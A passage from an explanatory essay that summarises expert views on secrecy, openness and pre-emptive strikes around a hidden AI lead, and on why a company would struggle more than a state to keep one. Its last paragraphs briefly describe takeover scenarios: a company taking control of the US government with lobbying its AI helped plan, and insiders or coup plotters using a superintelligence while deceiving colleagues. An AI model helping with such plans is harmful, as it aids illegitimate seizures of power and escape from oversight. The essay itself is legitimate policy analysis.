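She thinks governments and competing companies would need to see only test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress. She admits that a state that shared this information while its rival stayed secretive could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

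Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees with her about speed in the same collection. He writes that competition already pushes companies to neglect safety and security. Outside testers often get days or weeks to examine a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He argues that going faster would make accidents and thefts more likely.

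Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, so moving fast without openness could make matters worse. Rivals would have less time to interpret what they saw, and the leader would need to keep its secret for only a few months. Kreps also assumed that AI with general human abilities was 15 to 30 years away, so there would be a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short anyway.

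Openness could also alarm a rival. A government that learned it was 20 months behind might be more tempted to attack than one that believed it was four months behind. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do. A government could therefore strike because it fears AI can defeat its nuclear arsenal, even if Fearon is right that it can't. According to Mueller, the leading state could hide its AI facilities to make an attack look unlikely to succeed, or offer openness or shared technology to make an attack less attractive.

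Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose paper is also in the collection, explain that governments would find it hard to reveal just enough about their AI, because civilian and military systems often look the same and inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on markings, separate hardware or other standards to distinguish military systems. Such standards would do little to reveal a hidden lead in research, because a model that improves AI is neither clearly civilian nor clearly military.

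### Why a company would find it harder than a state

A state with a hidden AI lead mainly has to fear foreign governments, which must rely on spies, hackers or missiles to stop it. The state can use its own army and factories, and raise taxes to pay for research that earns no money. Christiano, who doubted that a company could get a decisive lead, thought it quite possible that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily.

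A company must also hide its lead from its own government or win that government's support. A foreign rival may need months to act, but the company's own government can cut off its electricity, seize its computers and arrest its managers within days of deciding to, without starting a war. The company's safety would therefore depend almost entirely on officials failing to notice the lead, believe in it or decide to act. Christiano expected that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take anyone else's.

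Officials might well hesitate to shut down a company that their country relied on for its economy or defence, especially if doing so could let China take the lead. The company could encourage this hesitation by telling officials about the benefits of its AI and playing down the rest. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and political campaigns that its AI had helped to plan, rather than by fighting it.

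If the company told the government everything, the two could hide the lead together. The company would get protection from spies and foreign sabotage, and the government would get a lead it hadn't had to build. But more people would know the secret, and the government could take over the project whenever it liked.

The danger could also come from a few people inside the company. Pimpale asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for officers planning a coup. If hours were enough, the insiders would have to deceive only their colleagues, and no government would have time to respond.
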